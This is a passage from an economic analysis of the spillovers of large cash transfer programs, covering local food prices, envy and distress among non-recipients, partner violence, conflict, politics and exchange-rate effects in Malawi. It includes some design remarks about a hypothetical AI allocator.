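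Some evidence supports the price explanation. Kandpal reported that the program harmed only children exposed to it in their first 1,000 days, counted from conception, when poor nutrition does the most lasting damage to growth. Recipients and non-recipients also began to eat differently. Across households, children's nutrition varied with the price of protein-rich foods but not with the price of staples. The program's benefit to recipients' children shrank as saturation rose, as it would if higher food prices reduced what the transfer could buy.

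This evidence doesn't separate the effect of food prices from the effects of other things that change when most of a village joins a program. Pantawid required families to use health services, so clinics may have become more crowded. The 2018 version of the study reported that non-recipients used less health care, but the later version does not find this. Prices may also be a poor measure of scarcity. If a shop sells out of eggs by noon, a family that arrives later can't buy any there, whatever the price. The price data are also noisy because they come from what households remembered paying.

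A public works program in Malawi presents a similar puzzle. It made non-recipients' food supply less secure, but according to Allen and Gentilini, the researchers tested for higher prices and found none. Either the price surveys missed an increase or the program caused the harm in another way.

The evidence that the program harmed these children is fairly strong, because a lottery chose the villages, but there is much weaker evidence that egg prices caused most of the harm. Bringing in more eggs might not help if the main problem is a crowded clinic. Innovations for Poverty Action, an organization that runs trials in poor countries, describes a ten-year follow-up of 1,300 children from the same 130 villages. The follow-up will measure their nutrition, schooling and cognitive development, and should show whether the harm lasted.

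### Why the studies differ

Rearranging the price formula gives an estimate of how easily supply expanded in each place. The table is based on the assumptions that demand rises in proportion to local income and that the demand elasticity is 0.8 everywhere.

| Place and goods | Rise in local income from transfers | Price rise | Implied supply elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khongoni, many goods | About 100% | About 1% | About 100 |
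| Siaya, many goods | 15% | 1.3% | About 11 |
| Less developed Mexican villages, food | 10% | 1.5% | About 6 |
| Philippine villages above median saturation, eggs | At least 15% | 6% | About 2 |

The Khongoni figure is too high, because GiveDirectly spread the payments over a year and the formula works best for small changes. But even if demand had risen by only 30%, the implied elasticity would be about 29. For the price of Philippine eggs to rise by 25%, supply would have had to barely respond, or demand for eggs would have had to grow much faster than income.

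Given these figures, the studies are compatible. In the Center for Global Development post's framework, prices rise substantially when transfers add a lot to local demand and local supply is also inelastic. If only one condition holds, the effect is modest at most. Demand rises more when many households receive money and when they expect it to continue. Supply is less elastic when a good is hard to transport or store and when a village has poor links to other markets. The Philippine villages met both conditions for eggs, while Khongoni met only the demand condition.

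Allen and Gentilini reach nearly the same conclusion, but they emphasize that prices usually don't rise. Kandpal objects that they start from the wrong question, because an average effect near zero doesn't help families in the places where prices do rise. Her question is more useful for an allocator. A system that tracked only average food prices would have detected almost no change in the Philippines, where Kandpal reported that the overall food price index rose by 1.1% between low and high saturation.

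Both conditions may hold in only a few places. By one estimate, about 4% of Philippine households live in such places, but that is still more than 4 million people, and they are likely to be among the poorest. So a program that ranks villages by need will tend to send money there first.

The rest of the evidence fits the framework loosely. Researchers tested the prices of 36 foods in the villages of Progresa, Mexico's national program, and found small rises for four: onions, lemons, coffee and eggs. Allen and Gentilini count all four as perishable, although coffee keeps for months. This is weak support, because about two of 36 tests would look significant by chance. An Indonesian study by Margaret Triyana provides a clearer example. Payments to pregnant women on the condition that a doctor or midwife attended the birth raised midwives' fees by 10%, and by more on remote islands than on Java.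 The program had directed all the new demand at midwives, and a country can't train more of them in a few months.

Researchers still disagree about whether transfers raise prices more in remote places. In Kenya and Mexico, food prices rose more in isolated markets, but Walker and colleagues' model predicts more inflation in busy towns, where shops and workers have less slack. Both can be right because slack makes it easier to expand the supply of some goods but not others. An idle shopkeeper can serve twice as many customers tomorrow, but hens can't lay twice as many eggs, so a remote village may have plenty of spare labor and almost no spare protein-rich food. An allocator would need to check the supply of particular foods instead of scoring each place as slack or tight.

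### Paying everyone in remote villages

Filmer and colleagues suggest that in selected places, targeting whole areas instead of individual households could avoid harm to non-recipients at moderate extra cost. This works mainly by compensating people for higher prices, since everyone in the village gets a transfer.

Suppose a village has 100 households with nearly equal incomes, and the poorest 65 receive payments worth 23% of their income. Village income rises by about 15%, and with a supply elasticity of 1, egg prices rise by 8.3%. Paying the other 35 households the same amount increases the village's income gain to 23% and the price rise to 12.8%. But a family that gains 23% in income and spends 5% of its budget on eggs is still far better off.

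Alternatively, the program can keep its budget fixed and pay all 100 households about 15% each. Egg prices then rise by the original 8.3%. Every household has some protection, but the poorest 65 get a third less than before. The harm from that cut depends on how much poorer they are than the other 35. In the Philippines, families just above the cutoff were nearly as poor as those just below it.

The extra cost may be modest because few places need this treatment. If 4% of a country's households live in such villages and a third of those households are outside the program, covering them adds about 1.3% of the country's households. Covering them also helps with harms that don't come from prices, as long as money can reduce those harms. But covering a single village doesn't help people in the next village who shop at the same market, so the program needs to cover the whole market area.

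An allocator could instead pay fewer people in each place. Aggarwal and colleagues paid less than about 13% of the population in any market area in Liberia and 7% in Malawi, and detected no significant inflation, even though each payment was worth about a year of household spending. This limits price rises but leaves out many poor families.

### Phasing, warnings and food

Phasing in transfers gives supply time to catch up. Suppose an area can expand its egg supply only slightly in a month but fully within a year. With a supply elasticity of 1, raising demand by 15% at once would increase the price by 8.3%. Three steps of 5%, each taken after supply has adjusted to the last, would limit each jump to about 2.8%. Households can still receive lump sums if the program pays villages around the same market at different times.

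Phasing payments works only if supply catches up. In Khongoni the price rise disappeared within five months. In the Philippines the effects were still there after two and a half years, and in Mexico they lasted for as long as researchers collected data. In a village with one shop and no road, phasing mostly spreads the harm over a longer period instead of reducing it.

Telling traders about the money in advance might let them stock up before the first customers arrive. Many sellers in Khongoni ordered more goods when demand rose. The Chiradzulu trial will test advance notice by informing some local businesses ahead of the payments. *High-Frequency Engel and Supply Curves in General Equilibrium* (Egger, Graff and colleagues, 2024), the proposal for that trial, describes a plan to measure whether the money draws in new traders and imports or causes inflation. A warning costs very little, so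 it is probably worth trying, but it could backfire where one trader controls the supply and learns exactly when customers will have cash.

Sending food is the only one of these remedies that researchers have compared with cash in a randomized trial of prices. The Mexican boxes clearly lowered the prices of the foods inside them, and did so where markets were weakest. But they hardly affected the prices of other foods, so trucking in rice would not make eggs cheaper. The problem in the Philippines was the price of fresh protein, not rice, so a useful box would need to contain a substitute that survives the journey, such as the canned fish and powdered milk in the Mexican one. Food also costs more to deliver than cash, gives families less choice and hurts nearby farmers who sell the same things. It makes most sense as a supplement for young children in a few isolated places.

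Better roads and cold storage would address the cause but take years to build. The Center for Global Development post points out that charities such as GiveDirectly aren't set up to build them, and that development banks usually handle roads and cash programs in separate departments.

In the meantime, programs can monitor prices, which both the post and Allen and Gentilini recommend as standard practice. For an allocator, the important prices are those of eggs, fish, milk and meat in the smallest markets. The allocator could delay the next round of payments when these rise faster than in similar places without the program. But prices in a single village are noisy. Even with data from 130 villages, the Philippine study could not establish whether egg prices had risen on average, so a system that waited for a statistically clear signal from one village would usually act too late. It would do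 better to decide before paying, based on saturation, payment size and road access.

Some programs raise payments when prices go up, so that recipients can still buy as much as before. If the transfers caused the price rise, the larger payments add demand to the same market and leave non-recipients further behind. An allocator that adjusts payments automatically would first have to work out whether its own transfers had raised prices.

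## Envy, violence and conflict around transfers

A family can be worse off because of a neighbor's transfer even if no price changes. For example, it may resent the neighbor's luck. Transfers can also lead to fights within couples and attract armed groups or politicians.

### Envy in Kenyan villages

The best-known evidence of envy comes from GiveDirectly's early trial in Kenya, which Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro used in 2015 to study people whose neighbors had become richer. The lottery between the $404 and $1,525 transfers wasn't balanced within each village, so some villages received more than others by chance. For example, a village where six of ten recipients got the larger transfer would receive $10,766, while a village where two of ten did would receive $6,282. Comparing the households that got nothing in each village shows the effect of having richer neighbors.

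Non-recipients were less satisfied with their lives the more money others in their village received. In the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*, Berk Özler points out that the estimated harm to non-recipients was larger than the gain to recipients. The program might have produced no average gain in well-being across all the poor households in a village where some were paid.

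The harm was to life satisfaction, a person's overall judgment of their life. The researchers found no similar change in happiness, stress or depression. Non-recipients' scores on a combined index of well-being did not fall significantly, and most of the effects disappeared over time.

Non-recipients may also be less satisfied because they are consuming less, whether or not they envy recipients. GiveWell (2018) reports that when average wealth in a village rose by $354, non-recipients' consumption of everyday goods fell by about 14%, although the estimate is imprecise.

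Researchers also disagree about what bothered non-recipients. The 2015 study tested whether neighbors' money harmed them more when a few households held most of it. The economist Jason Kerwin took the results to mean that only the neighbors' average wealth mattered. Özler objects that the trial can't separate the effect of average wealth from that of inequality, because every transfer raised both. If Kerwin is right, dividing the same money among more neighbors would not make the remaining non-recipients feel better.

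### Teenage girls in Malawi

A trial in Malawi provides stronger evidence that transfers can distress people who are left out. *Income Shocks and Adolescent Mental Health*, by Baird, de Hoop and Özler, examines a two-year program of monthly payments to school-age girls and their families. Some girls received the money unconditionally, while others received it only if they attended school regularly. The researchers used a 12-question screening test for anxiety, depression and social withdrawal.

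Among girls who were in school at the start, unconditional payments reduced the likelihood of psychological distress by 38% compared with girls in areas without the program. Conditional payments reduced it by less, 17%, perhaps because a girl worries more when her family's income depends on her attendance. Payments had no effect on the mental health of girls who had already dropped out.

The program also left out some eligible girls in the areas where it paid others, and distress rose among those left out. According to Özler, the increase was large enough to cancel the benefit across the village. Suppose a village has 100 eligible girls, 40 of whom would be distressed without the program, and the program pays 50 of the 100. The number of distressed girls among those paid falls by 38%, from 20 to about 12. If the number rises from 20 to 28 among the other 50, the village has about as many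 distressed girls as it would without the program.

Lost income is a less likely explanation here than in Kenya. Researchers found no harm to the unpaid girls' schooling, and no effect on marriage, pregnancy or sexually transmitted infections. If anything, recipients' siblings seemed to do slightly better, perhaps because they shared in the money. The girls who became distressed lived in other households and qualified for the same payments.

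### Does singling people out cause the harm?

In both trials, a lottery chose who received the money from among equally eligible people. In the larger Kenyan experiment in Siaya, GiveDirectly instead paid every household with a thatched roof in the chosen villages. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya* (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2018) reports that well-being rose by 0.09 SD among recipients and by 0.11 SD among their better-off neighbors, who reported more happiness and less stress. The amount of money paid in nearby villages made little difference to anyone's well-being.

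The early trial and the Siaya experiment differed in three ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the lottery. Only about 9% of households in the paid villages received money in the early trial, against a third in Siaya. The Siaya households that missed out could see why, because the roof rule became widely known, although GiveDirectly had kept it secret at first to prevent cheating. Those households also earned more because of the program, which may have improved their mood more than a fair rule did.

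*The impact of cash transfers on subjective wellbeing and mental health* (McGuire, Bach-Mortensen and Kaiser, 2020) pooled four trials that measured the well-being of non-recipients. GiveDirectly delivered the money in all but the Malawi trial.

| Trial | Months after the program began | Effect on non-recipients' well-being (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GiveDirectly's early Kenyan trial | 9 | 0.08 SD (0.01 to 0.15) |
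| The same trial | 41 | −0.19 SD (−0.27 to −0.12) |
| Girls in Malawi | 12 | −0.10 SD (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| The same trial | 24 | −0.01 SD (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| Siaya experiment | 19 | 0.04 SD (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Another GiveDirectly trial | 13 | 0.01 SD (−0.03 to 0.05) |
| Average | | −0.01 SD (−0.06 to 0.03) |

Results from the early Kenyan trial appear to conflict. Non-recipients in villages with transfers were slightly better off than people in villages without them after nine months, when envy should have been strong, but much worse off after more than three years. The later figure is the worst in the table but also one of the least reliable, because GiveWell identifies two important weaknesses in that survey's methods.

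A small average effect on non-recipients can still matter because each recipient can have many neighbors. McGuire and colleagues estimate that transfers raise recipients' well-being by about 0.10 SD. In Siaya, where there are about four non-recipient households near each recipient household, a loss of 0.01 SD each would total 0.04, well below the recipient's gain. At the lower end of the interval, the total loss would be 0.24, more than twice the gain. In a village where only 9% of households receive money, there are about ten non-recipient households for each recipient household, so a loss of 0.01 SD each would cancel the gain. Four trials are too few to establish whether cash raises or lowers the well-being of a whole community when it reaches only a few households.

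It is plausible but unproven that singling people out causes the harm. The Malawi results support this idea, but two other studies count against it. The last trial in the table measured households that were not paid but lived near recipients, and found no change. *Cash-like vouchers improve psychological well-being of vulnerable and displaced persons* studied aid to people displaced by war in Congo, where a lottery gave vouchers to some vulnerable households and not to others. It reports no evidence that this weakened social cohesion in the villages.

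Programs can act before the evidence is clear, because avoiding lotteries between neighbors often costs little. GiveDirectly stopped letting researchers randomize within communities except in special cases, and arranged to pay most of the eligible households that had lost earlier lotteries. It then moved toward paying nearly everyone in a village. For programs that can't afford this, Özler suggests reducing payments gradually as need falls. Under a strict cutoff, a family just below the line might get $1,000 while one just above it gets nothing, even though their incomes are almost the same. With a sliding scale, the second family might get only slightly less than the first.

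Özler also thinks people accept exclusion more easily when they know the rule and local people had a say in it. He compares a lottery to a university that promotes one of two equally accomplished professors without explaining why. An AI allocator that scored each household from phone records could seem just as arbitrary, because villagers can see whether a roof is thatched but can't check why two families with the same roof and number of children got different scores.

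### When payments stop

In Malawi, the mental health gains among paid girls faded soon after the payments ended. The distress among unpaid girls faded too, which suggests that both effects depended on some girls receiving money while others did not. More generally, McGuire and colleagues found that the effect on recipients' well-being shrank between surveys in six of the seven studies that measured it more than once.

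The Malawi results show that recipients lost gains after the payments ended, but not that they ended up worse off than if the payments had never started. However, that program was a two-year experiment, and GiveDirectly told Kenyan recipients in advance not to expect more money, so we can learn little from these trials about unexpected cuts. A family that has borrowed against next year's payments, or taken a child out of work to attend school, could be in serious trouble if the money stops without warning.

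The closest evidence concerns unreliable government programs. In *Anti-poverty programs can change how people see the state and each other*, Kosec and Mo summarize their review of nearly 90 studies from six continents. They found that transfers can reduce confidence in public institutions when people can't predict whether a payment will arrive or suspect that officials choose recipients arbitrarily.

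An AI allocator could easily create this problem while trying to use money well. If it recalculated every household's need each month and moved money to whoever scored highest, many families would gain and lose payments without understanding why. If the program's fund is tied to a company's share price, a fall in that price could also force sudden cuts. The program can avoid both problems by setting aside the full cost of the promised payments before it enrolls anyone, and by applying new scores only to new recipients.

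### Violence between partners

Cash can reduce domestic violence by relieving the stress of poverty. It can also help a woman refuse demands or leave a violent partner. But a husband may use violence to take money from his wife, or to reassert control when her income threatens his position in the household. J-PAL's *The impacts of economic interventions on intimate partner violence* notes that several of these effects can occur at once and cancel out on average.

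Poor women report more violence in many countries, but this doesn't show that poverty causes it. *Cash*, an International Growth Centre article by researchers who conducted a Kenyan study, notes that abuse can also make someone unable to work, and that discriminatory laws and customs may explain why countries with more poverty also have more violence.

*Income Changes and Intimate Partner Violence* reports the effects of transfers averaging $709. It uses the part of GiveDirectly's early trial in which a lottery decided whether the husband or the wife received the money.

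| Who received the money | Physical violence | Sexual violence |
|---|---|---|
| Wife | −0.26 SD | −0.22 SD |
| Husband | −0.18 SD | No clear change |
| Neither, but others in the village did | −0.16 SD | Not reported in the summary |

Paying both men and women helps distinguish between the explanations. If husbands simply used violence to take whatever their wives had, violence should have risen when wives were paid, because there was more to take. The researchers conclude that husbands use violence to obtain resources but otherwise dislike it. On that view, a better-off household has less to fight about, whichever spouse received the transfer. But relief from poverty doesn't explain why sexual violence clearly fell only when women received the money, so women's stronger position in the marriage may also have mattered.

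The fall in reported violence among women whose households received nothing is harder to explain, since they had neither more money nor a stronger position. Men may have copied neighbors who had become less violent, or women may have become less willing to report violence to interviewers. The estimated fall is nearly as large as the effect of paying husbands, so if it is real, counting only recipients could miss much of the benefit. It also makes the role of envy harder to judge, because the estimate comes from the same villages where non-recipients' life satisfaction fell as their neighbors got richer.

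These effects are measured on a scale built from women's answers, so they don't show how many women stopped being beaten. The early trial found an improvement in women's position, which the larger Kenyan experiment has not clearly confirmed. GiveDirectly's *New research results* (2019) reports that measures of female empowerment did not change significantly for recipients or non-recipients in Siaya.

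Other studies give mixed but mostly encouraging results. J-PAL describes a review of 22 studies of economic programs, not all of them cash transfers, in low- and middle-income countries. Violence fell in nine, did not change in seven and rose in two. An abstract for a 2026 talk, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, reported declines in some measures of partner violence in a guaranteed-income experiment, although few participants reported any violence. Decision-making power within households hardly changed, so the declines may be due more to reduced stress than to a shift in control, but this evidence is only suggestive.

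Even if transfers reduce domestic violence on average, some husbands may become more violent. In Siaya, GiveDirectly's staff phoned recipients after payments, ran a help line, and sometimes delayed transfers while couples worked out a conflict. These steps take time, and a system designed to allocate money quickly might skip them. If 1% of households reported a serious conflict, a system enrolling 5,500 households a day would have 55 new cases a day, and someone would have to handle each one. Paying women is a reasonable default on the Kenyan evidence, but a woman who thinks the money would put her in danger needs a private way to refuse it or have it paid differently.

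### Armed conflict

Economic theory doesn't clearly predict whether cash transfers make war more or less likely. People with more income have less reason to join an armed group, and those who value a government program may be more willing to help the government. But cash also gives armed groups something to steal or tax, and insurgents may attack a program that makes the government popular.

Crost, Felter and Johnston (2016), in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*, tested whether cash transfers affect conflict in the Philippines, where a lottery determined which villages would join the government's conditional cash program. In the first nine months, villages in the program had substantially fewer conflict-related incidents than the others. Insurgents also lost influence in those villages, which makes it unlikely that fighting fell because they had taken full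 control.

Both results come from comparing villages with one another. If insurgents left the paid villages and fought in unpaid ones, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. Nine months is also short for a program whose payments continued for years.

The same kind of program can reduce one harm while causing another. In the Philippines, cash transfers were associated with fewer conflict incidents, but also with worse nutrition among some children whose families just missed the income cutoff. An allocator that combined these effects into a single "social harm" score could hide the damage to those children, because the gain in security would offset it.

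The Philippine result is weak evidence about large lump sums from a foreign charity. Insurgents have more reason to rob a village where every adult has just received $550 than one where poor families get a modest monthly payment. A charity's program may also win less support for the government, because people may not associate the program with it.

Who gets the money also seems to matter. Kosec and Mo report that transfers can increase crime or conflict when benefits meant for the poor reach better-off households, or when people think the program helps outsiders. Aid to refugees is one example, since the families hosting them may be just as poor. But if a program is openly meant for everyone in a village, paying richer households doesn't break its rules. Kosec and Mo also found that broad programs cause less resentment than narrowly targeted ones.

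### Trust in the state and votes for politicians

The most consistent finding in Kosec and Mo's review is that transfers increase support for incumbent politicians, especially when people consider the program fair and well run. Transfers can also raise trust in institutions and participation in politics. The effects on trust and social cohesion were larger among women, unskilled workers and the very poor.

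Voters are supposed to reward governments that help them, so more votes for a government that runs a good program are not necessarily a harm. The concern is stronger when politicians take credit for money they did not provide, or suggest that families will lose it if the opposition wins. Support for incumbents rises in either case, so researchers can't use it alone to tell whether voters are rewarding a good program or responding to these tactics.

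Who gets the credit depends partly on how the program presents itself. Kosec and Mo found that the benefits don't necessarily increase support for the government when people attribute the payments to a charity or a foreign donor. They recommend making the government's role visible, setting clear eligibility rules and giving people a way to complain. This is sensible advice for a public program in a democracy, but it fits less well when a company's foundation provides the money and the government does little more than give permission. It could be dangerous where the government is repressive.

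For an AI allocator, the timing of payments may matter as much as their label. A system that sends money wherever it can pay fastest could pay the president's home region a month before an election because that region's registration records were ready first. Avoiding payments close to elections would reduce this risk but make families wait. The system could instead choose the order of payment by lottery, as GiveDirectly did in Khongoni, and publish the order in advance. Local officials would then find it hard to claim that a village was paid early for its loyalty.

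## How much foreign money a national economy can absorb

GiveDirectly raises much of its money in dollars, but a shopkeeper in Malawi wants kwacha, the national currency. Somebody has to buy the dollars before the charity can pay recipients in kwacha, and the effect on the national economy depends on what the buyers do with those dollars. Trials that compare places within one country can't measure this effect.

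### Who buys the dollars

Suppose a charity brings $100 million into a country. It sells the dollars to commercial banks for local currency, which it sends to recipients' phones. The banks sell some dollars to importers, who pay foreign suppliers for fuel, fertilizer or roofing sheets. People who want to save abroad may buy some too. The central bank may buy the rest with newly created local money and add them to its reserves, the foreign currency it holds for emergencies.

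All the dollars have to end up somewhere:

*F* = Δ*M* − Δ*X* + Δ*A*

A foreign inflow *F* equals Δ*M* − Δ*X* + Δ*A*, where Δ*M* is the rise in imports, Δ*X* is the change in exports and Δ*A* is the rise in foreign assets held by residents and the central bank. For example, a charity's $100 million inflow is fully accounted for if imports rise by $60 million, exports fall by $10 million and reserves rise by $30 million. The fall in exports counts because the charity's dollars replace those that exporters no longer earn.

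Imports often rise some time after the payments. A recipient pays a local builder for a roof, the builder buys iron sheets from a hardware shop, and weeks later the shop orders more from abroad. Until then, the dollars may sit in a bank. If banks have more dollars than customers want at the current exchange rate, the local currency strengthens against the dollar.

### Dutch disease

The real exchange rate compares prices at home with prices abroad:

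*Q* = *P* / (*E* × *P*\*)

*P* is the domestic price level, *P*\* is the foreign price level, and *E* is the number of kwacha per dollar. The real exchange rate appreciates when *Q* rises, because a dollar buys fewer kwacha or domestic prices go up.

Suppose an exporter sells a bag of nuts abroad for $1. At 4,000 kwacha to the dollar, with local costs of 3,600, the profit is 400 kwacha. The profit halves if the dollar falls by 5% to 3,800 kwacha, or if wages and other local costs rise by 200 kwacha. The exporter can't charge more, because foreign buyers can get nuts elsewhere, but a builder facing higher costs can, because customers can't import construction work. Workers and money therefore move from exporting to construction and other local services. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the difficulties of Dutch manufacturers once the Netherlands began exporting natural gas.

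Losing some exports isn't necessarily bad. The country receives dollars it would otherwise have to earn, so some people who worked for foreign customers can work for local ones. *The Macroeconomic Challenge of More Aid* (Aiyar, Berg and Hussain, 2005), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) article, describes some real appreciation as part of how aid is supposed to work.

A few years of generous transfers could slow long-run growth. Exporters learn from foreign competitors and customers, and those that close during the transfers may not reopen afterward. In a Center for Global Development post, David Roodman illustrated this risk by imagining that Japan had found oil in 1950 and abandoned manufacturing. It might have become richer for a while but ended up poorer.

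### Absorbing aid and spending it

Aiyar and colleagues distinguish absorbing aid from spending it. A country absorbs aid when its current account deficit, excluding aid, widens, which in practice means it imports more or exports less. A government spends aid when its budget deficit, excluding aid, widens. The central bank largely controls absorption through its dollar sales, while the finance ministry controls spending, so one can happen without the other.

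The study covers five African countries that received large increases in aid around 2000. The table shows how much of the additional aid each country absorbed and spent.

| Country | Absorbed | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 0% | 7% |
| Ethiopia | 20% | 0% |
| Uganda | 27% | 74% |
| Tanzania | 0% | 91% |
| Mozambique | 66% | 100% |

Ghana and Ethiopia saved most of the foreign money because their reserves would have covered only 1.3 and 2.2 months of imports, respectively. The governments of Mozambique, Uganda and Tanzania spent most of it, while their central banks held back dollars to protect exporters. Together, these policies put more local money into circulation without a matching rise in imports. In Mozambique, which was also recovering from floods, the money created by the central bank grew by 53% in 2001, and inflation passed 20% early the next year. Uganda and Tanzania kept underlying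 inflation below 10%, partly by selling government debt to take money out of circulation, but this raised interest rates and squeezed private borrowers.

None of the five countries' currencies appreciated significantly in real terms over the period. The countries avoided appreciation partly by leaving the dollars unused, so this doesn't show that aid is harmless to exporters. When Tanzania later sold more of the dollars, absorption rose sharply and its currency appreciated somewhat in real terms.

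When a charity pays households directly, they decide whether to spend the money, rather than the finance ministry. Recipients in Siaya spent nearly all of it, and a government could offset that only by raising taxes or cutting its own spending. The central bank still decides whether to sell or keep the dollars it buys. If it keeps them, the program works like a stimulus that the country could have financed by printing money. This may still raise output where shops and workers are idle, but the country gets no use from the dollars, which it couldn't have produced itself, except as reserves.

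### Aid and export industries

The best-known evidence of Dutch disease from aid comes from Rajan and Subramanian (2009), in *Aid, Dutch Disease, and Manufacturing Growth*. Comparing growth in countries that get a lot of aid with growth in those that get little is unreliable, because donors often help countries that are already doing badly. Rajan and Subramanian instead compared industries within each country:

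*g*ᵢⱼ = *c*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ + *b* × *s*ᵢⱼ + *α* × *A*ⱼ × *H*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢⱼ is the yearly growth of industry *i* in country *j*. The term *c*ⱼ captures anything that affects all of a country's industries equally, such as a war, and *d*ᵢ captures anything that affects one industry equally in every country. The variable *s*ᵢⱼ is the industry's initial share of manufacturing, and *A*ⱼ is aid as a share of GDP. The indicator *H*ᵢ is 1 for industries that typically export a lot and 0 for the rest. If aid harms exporters, *α* should be negative.

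In data on 32 countries in the 1980s, including Malawi, each additional percentage point of GDP received in aid was associated with exporting industries growing about 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly relative to other industries. For textiles, clothing, leather and footwear, the gap was about 1 point. These are large effects, since the average industry grew by 1.8% a year. The estimates for 15 countries in the 1990s were slightly larger.

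Donors might favor countries whose currencies are already overvalued. To address this, Rajan and Subramanian predicted aid from colonial ties, shared languages and other features of the donor's relationship with each country, and the estimated effect of aid became larger. They also found that countries with more aid had stronger currencies than their incomes would suggest, and that aid's separate effect shrank once they accounted for this overvaluation. Both results fit the exchange rate explanation.

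But the comparison shows only that exporting industries grew more slowly than others in the same country. The same gap would appear if aid left exporters unharmed and helped industries that export little, such as brickmaking, grow faster. An earlier version, *What Undermines Aid's Impact on Growth?* (Rajan and Subramanian 2005), also reports slower growth in manufacturing as a whole, but that finding has the problems that come with comparing countries. Neither version shows that aid lowered a country's total income.

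### Diminishing returns or a big push

Even if some aid raises growth, a country may run out of good uses for more of it. Michael Clemens, Steven Radelet and Rikhil Bhavnani argued in 2004 that researchers had missed the benefits of aid by lumping together projects that take very different lengths of time to affect growth. They looked separately at aid that could plausibly raise growth within about four years, such as money for roads. This aid was associated with faster growth, but the gain from each additional dollar shrank as aid rose relative to GDP. Rajan and Subramanian note that Subramanian and another economist, Kumar, questioned how robust the findings were.

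Researchers often model aid's diminishing effect on growth as *aA* − *bA*², where *A* is aid as a percentage of GDP. One more point of aid adds roughly *a* − 2*bA* to growth. With made-up values of 0.4 for *a* and 0.02 for *b*, the first point of aid adds almost 0.4 points of growth. When aid is 5% of GDP, another point adds about 0.2, and at 10% it adds nothing. A curve of this shape must eventually turn down, even if hardly any country in the data has received that much aid, so its peak is a poor guide to how much a country can absorb.

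The case for a big push is that returns may rise before they fall. In 1943 the economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan described a new shoe factory whose workers spend only a little of their wages on shoes. On its own the factory fails for lack of customers, but if many industries start together, their workers buy one another's goods. In the 2000s Jeffrey Sachs and others made a related case for aid, arguing that roads, clinics, schools and fertilizer do much more together than separately, and that small amounts of aid leave the poorest countries stuck in poverty.

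This argument gives only limited support to a very large cash program. Cash provides the customers, but Sachs's version also depends on public investment that households can't make. Such investment could limit Dutch disease too. A new port, for example, makes exporting cheaper, which a new roof bought with a cash transfer doesn't do. Aiyar and colleagues point out that aid spent on raising productivity can dampen or even reverse the effect of a stronger currency.

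### How far the aid evidence applies to household cash

When a charity sells dollars for kwacha, the effect on the currency market is the same whether a ministry or a farmer then spends the kwacha, but the effect on wages may be quite different. In poor countries, governments use aid to hire scarce workers whom exporters also need, such as engineers, nurses and managers. Poor households mostly buy food, building materials and unskilled labor. Rajan and Subramanian expect less appreciation when aid pays for imports or for workers who aren't in short supply, so household cash should raise exporters' costs less than government hiring does.

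Remittances, the money migrants send home, are a closer comparison. In the 2005 version of their paper, Rajan and Subramanian found that remittances did not seem to harm competitiveness. This is encouraging, but remittances differ from charitable cash transfers in two ways. A migrant can send less when the exchange rate is bad, while a charity that has promised $550 per person usually sends it anyway. Remittances also tend to continue for years, while GiveDirectly's lump sums arrive once.

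A one-time payment is less likely than ongoing aid to cause a permanent appreciation of the currency, but it gives importers and the central bank less time to adjust. The aid evidence therefore supports the claim that foreign inflows can cause appreciation better than it supports any particular estimate of how much cash for households an economy can absorb.

### Malawi's two exchange rates

Malawi shows how much an economy's ability to absorb foreign money depends on currency policy. *Does Malawi's Exchange Rate Regime Keep Prices Low?* (2026), a presentation by Malawi's National Planning Commission and the International Food Policy Research Institute, puts the official rate in May 2026 at about 1,750 kwacha to the dollar. The rate on the parallel market, outside official channels, was about 4,000. Few people can get dollars at the official rate. The country's foreign currency reserves no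 longer cover one month of imports, according to *No One Is Stepping In for People in the Poorest Places*, a Center for Global Development post written with GiveDirectly's chief executive.

$550 buys about 960,000 kwacha at the official rate and 2.2 million at the parallel rate. A charity that has to use the official rate therefore delivers less than half as much local money, and the difference benefits whoever buys the dollars cheaply. Recipients can't make up the loss through lower prices, because the prices of maize and other food follow the parallel rate (NPC & IFPRI). GiveDirectly has raised its average payment from $550 to $670 to preserve purchasing power. We would expect this if the charity gets a nearly fixed number of kwacha per dollar while prices rise, though the post doesn't give the rate it receives.

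Malawi is so short of dollars that the inflow of dollars could be almost as useful as the cash given to recipients. The country imports all its fuel, fertilizer and medicines, so an importer who gets dollars may be able to put trucks back on the road. But a central bank with such low reserves has good reason to keep the dollars, as Ghana's did. Or the government might use them to defend the official exchange rate for longer, which would prolong the harm to exporters who have to sell their dollars at that rate.

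If more dollars reached the parallel market instead, the kwacha would strengthen there and imported maize would get cheaper. Most poor people would gain, because fewer than two in ten Malawian households grow more maize than they eat, and only one in 20 among the poorest fifth. Informal exporters and the few households that sell maize would lose.

Malawi's government could do more for a dollar-funded program by merging the official and parallel exchange rates than a charity could by improving its choice of recipients. Changaya, Comstock and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Malawi's exchange rate regime keep prices low?* that merging the rates would not cause runaway inflation, because most prices already reflect the parallel rate. In the NPC & IFPRI simulation, a single rate of 4,400 kwacha per dollar, together with recent fuel price increases, leaves consumer prices 5.3% above their level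 before October 2025, or 4.1% for poor households. A charity that now gets the official rate would receive two and a half times as many kwacha per dollar.

The simulation includes only higher costs passed on to customers, and sellers may raise prices by more. After fuel prices rose by 42% in January, bus fares rose by 66%. Changaya and colleagues also warn that a one-time devaluation would bring little relief without sound budgets, credible policy and growing exports.

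### What changes as a program grows

*Cash Transfers in Developing Countries* (Mendes, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2026) models how the effects of a program in Malawi change as it expands. The model divides the country into an area that receives cash and an area that doesn't, and uses survey data collected in Chiradzulu before the payments. In the model, each dollar of temporary transfers raises output in the area that receives cash by about a dollar.

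Recipients buy some goods from the rest of the country, which raises output there. But the foreign money also strengthens the currency, which lowers output there by reducing exports. According to the October 2026 abstract on the San Francisco Fed's *Thuy Lan Nguyen* page, the export loss is larger under Malawi's limits on moving money abroad and its parallel exchange rates. Total national output therefore rises by less than output in the area that receives the transfers.

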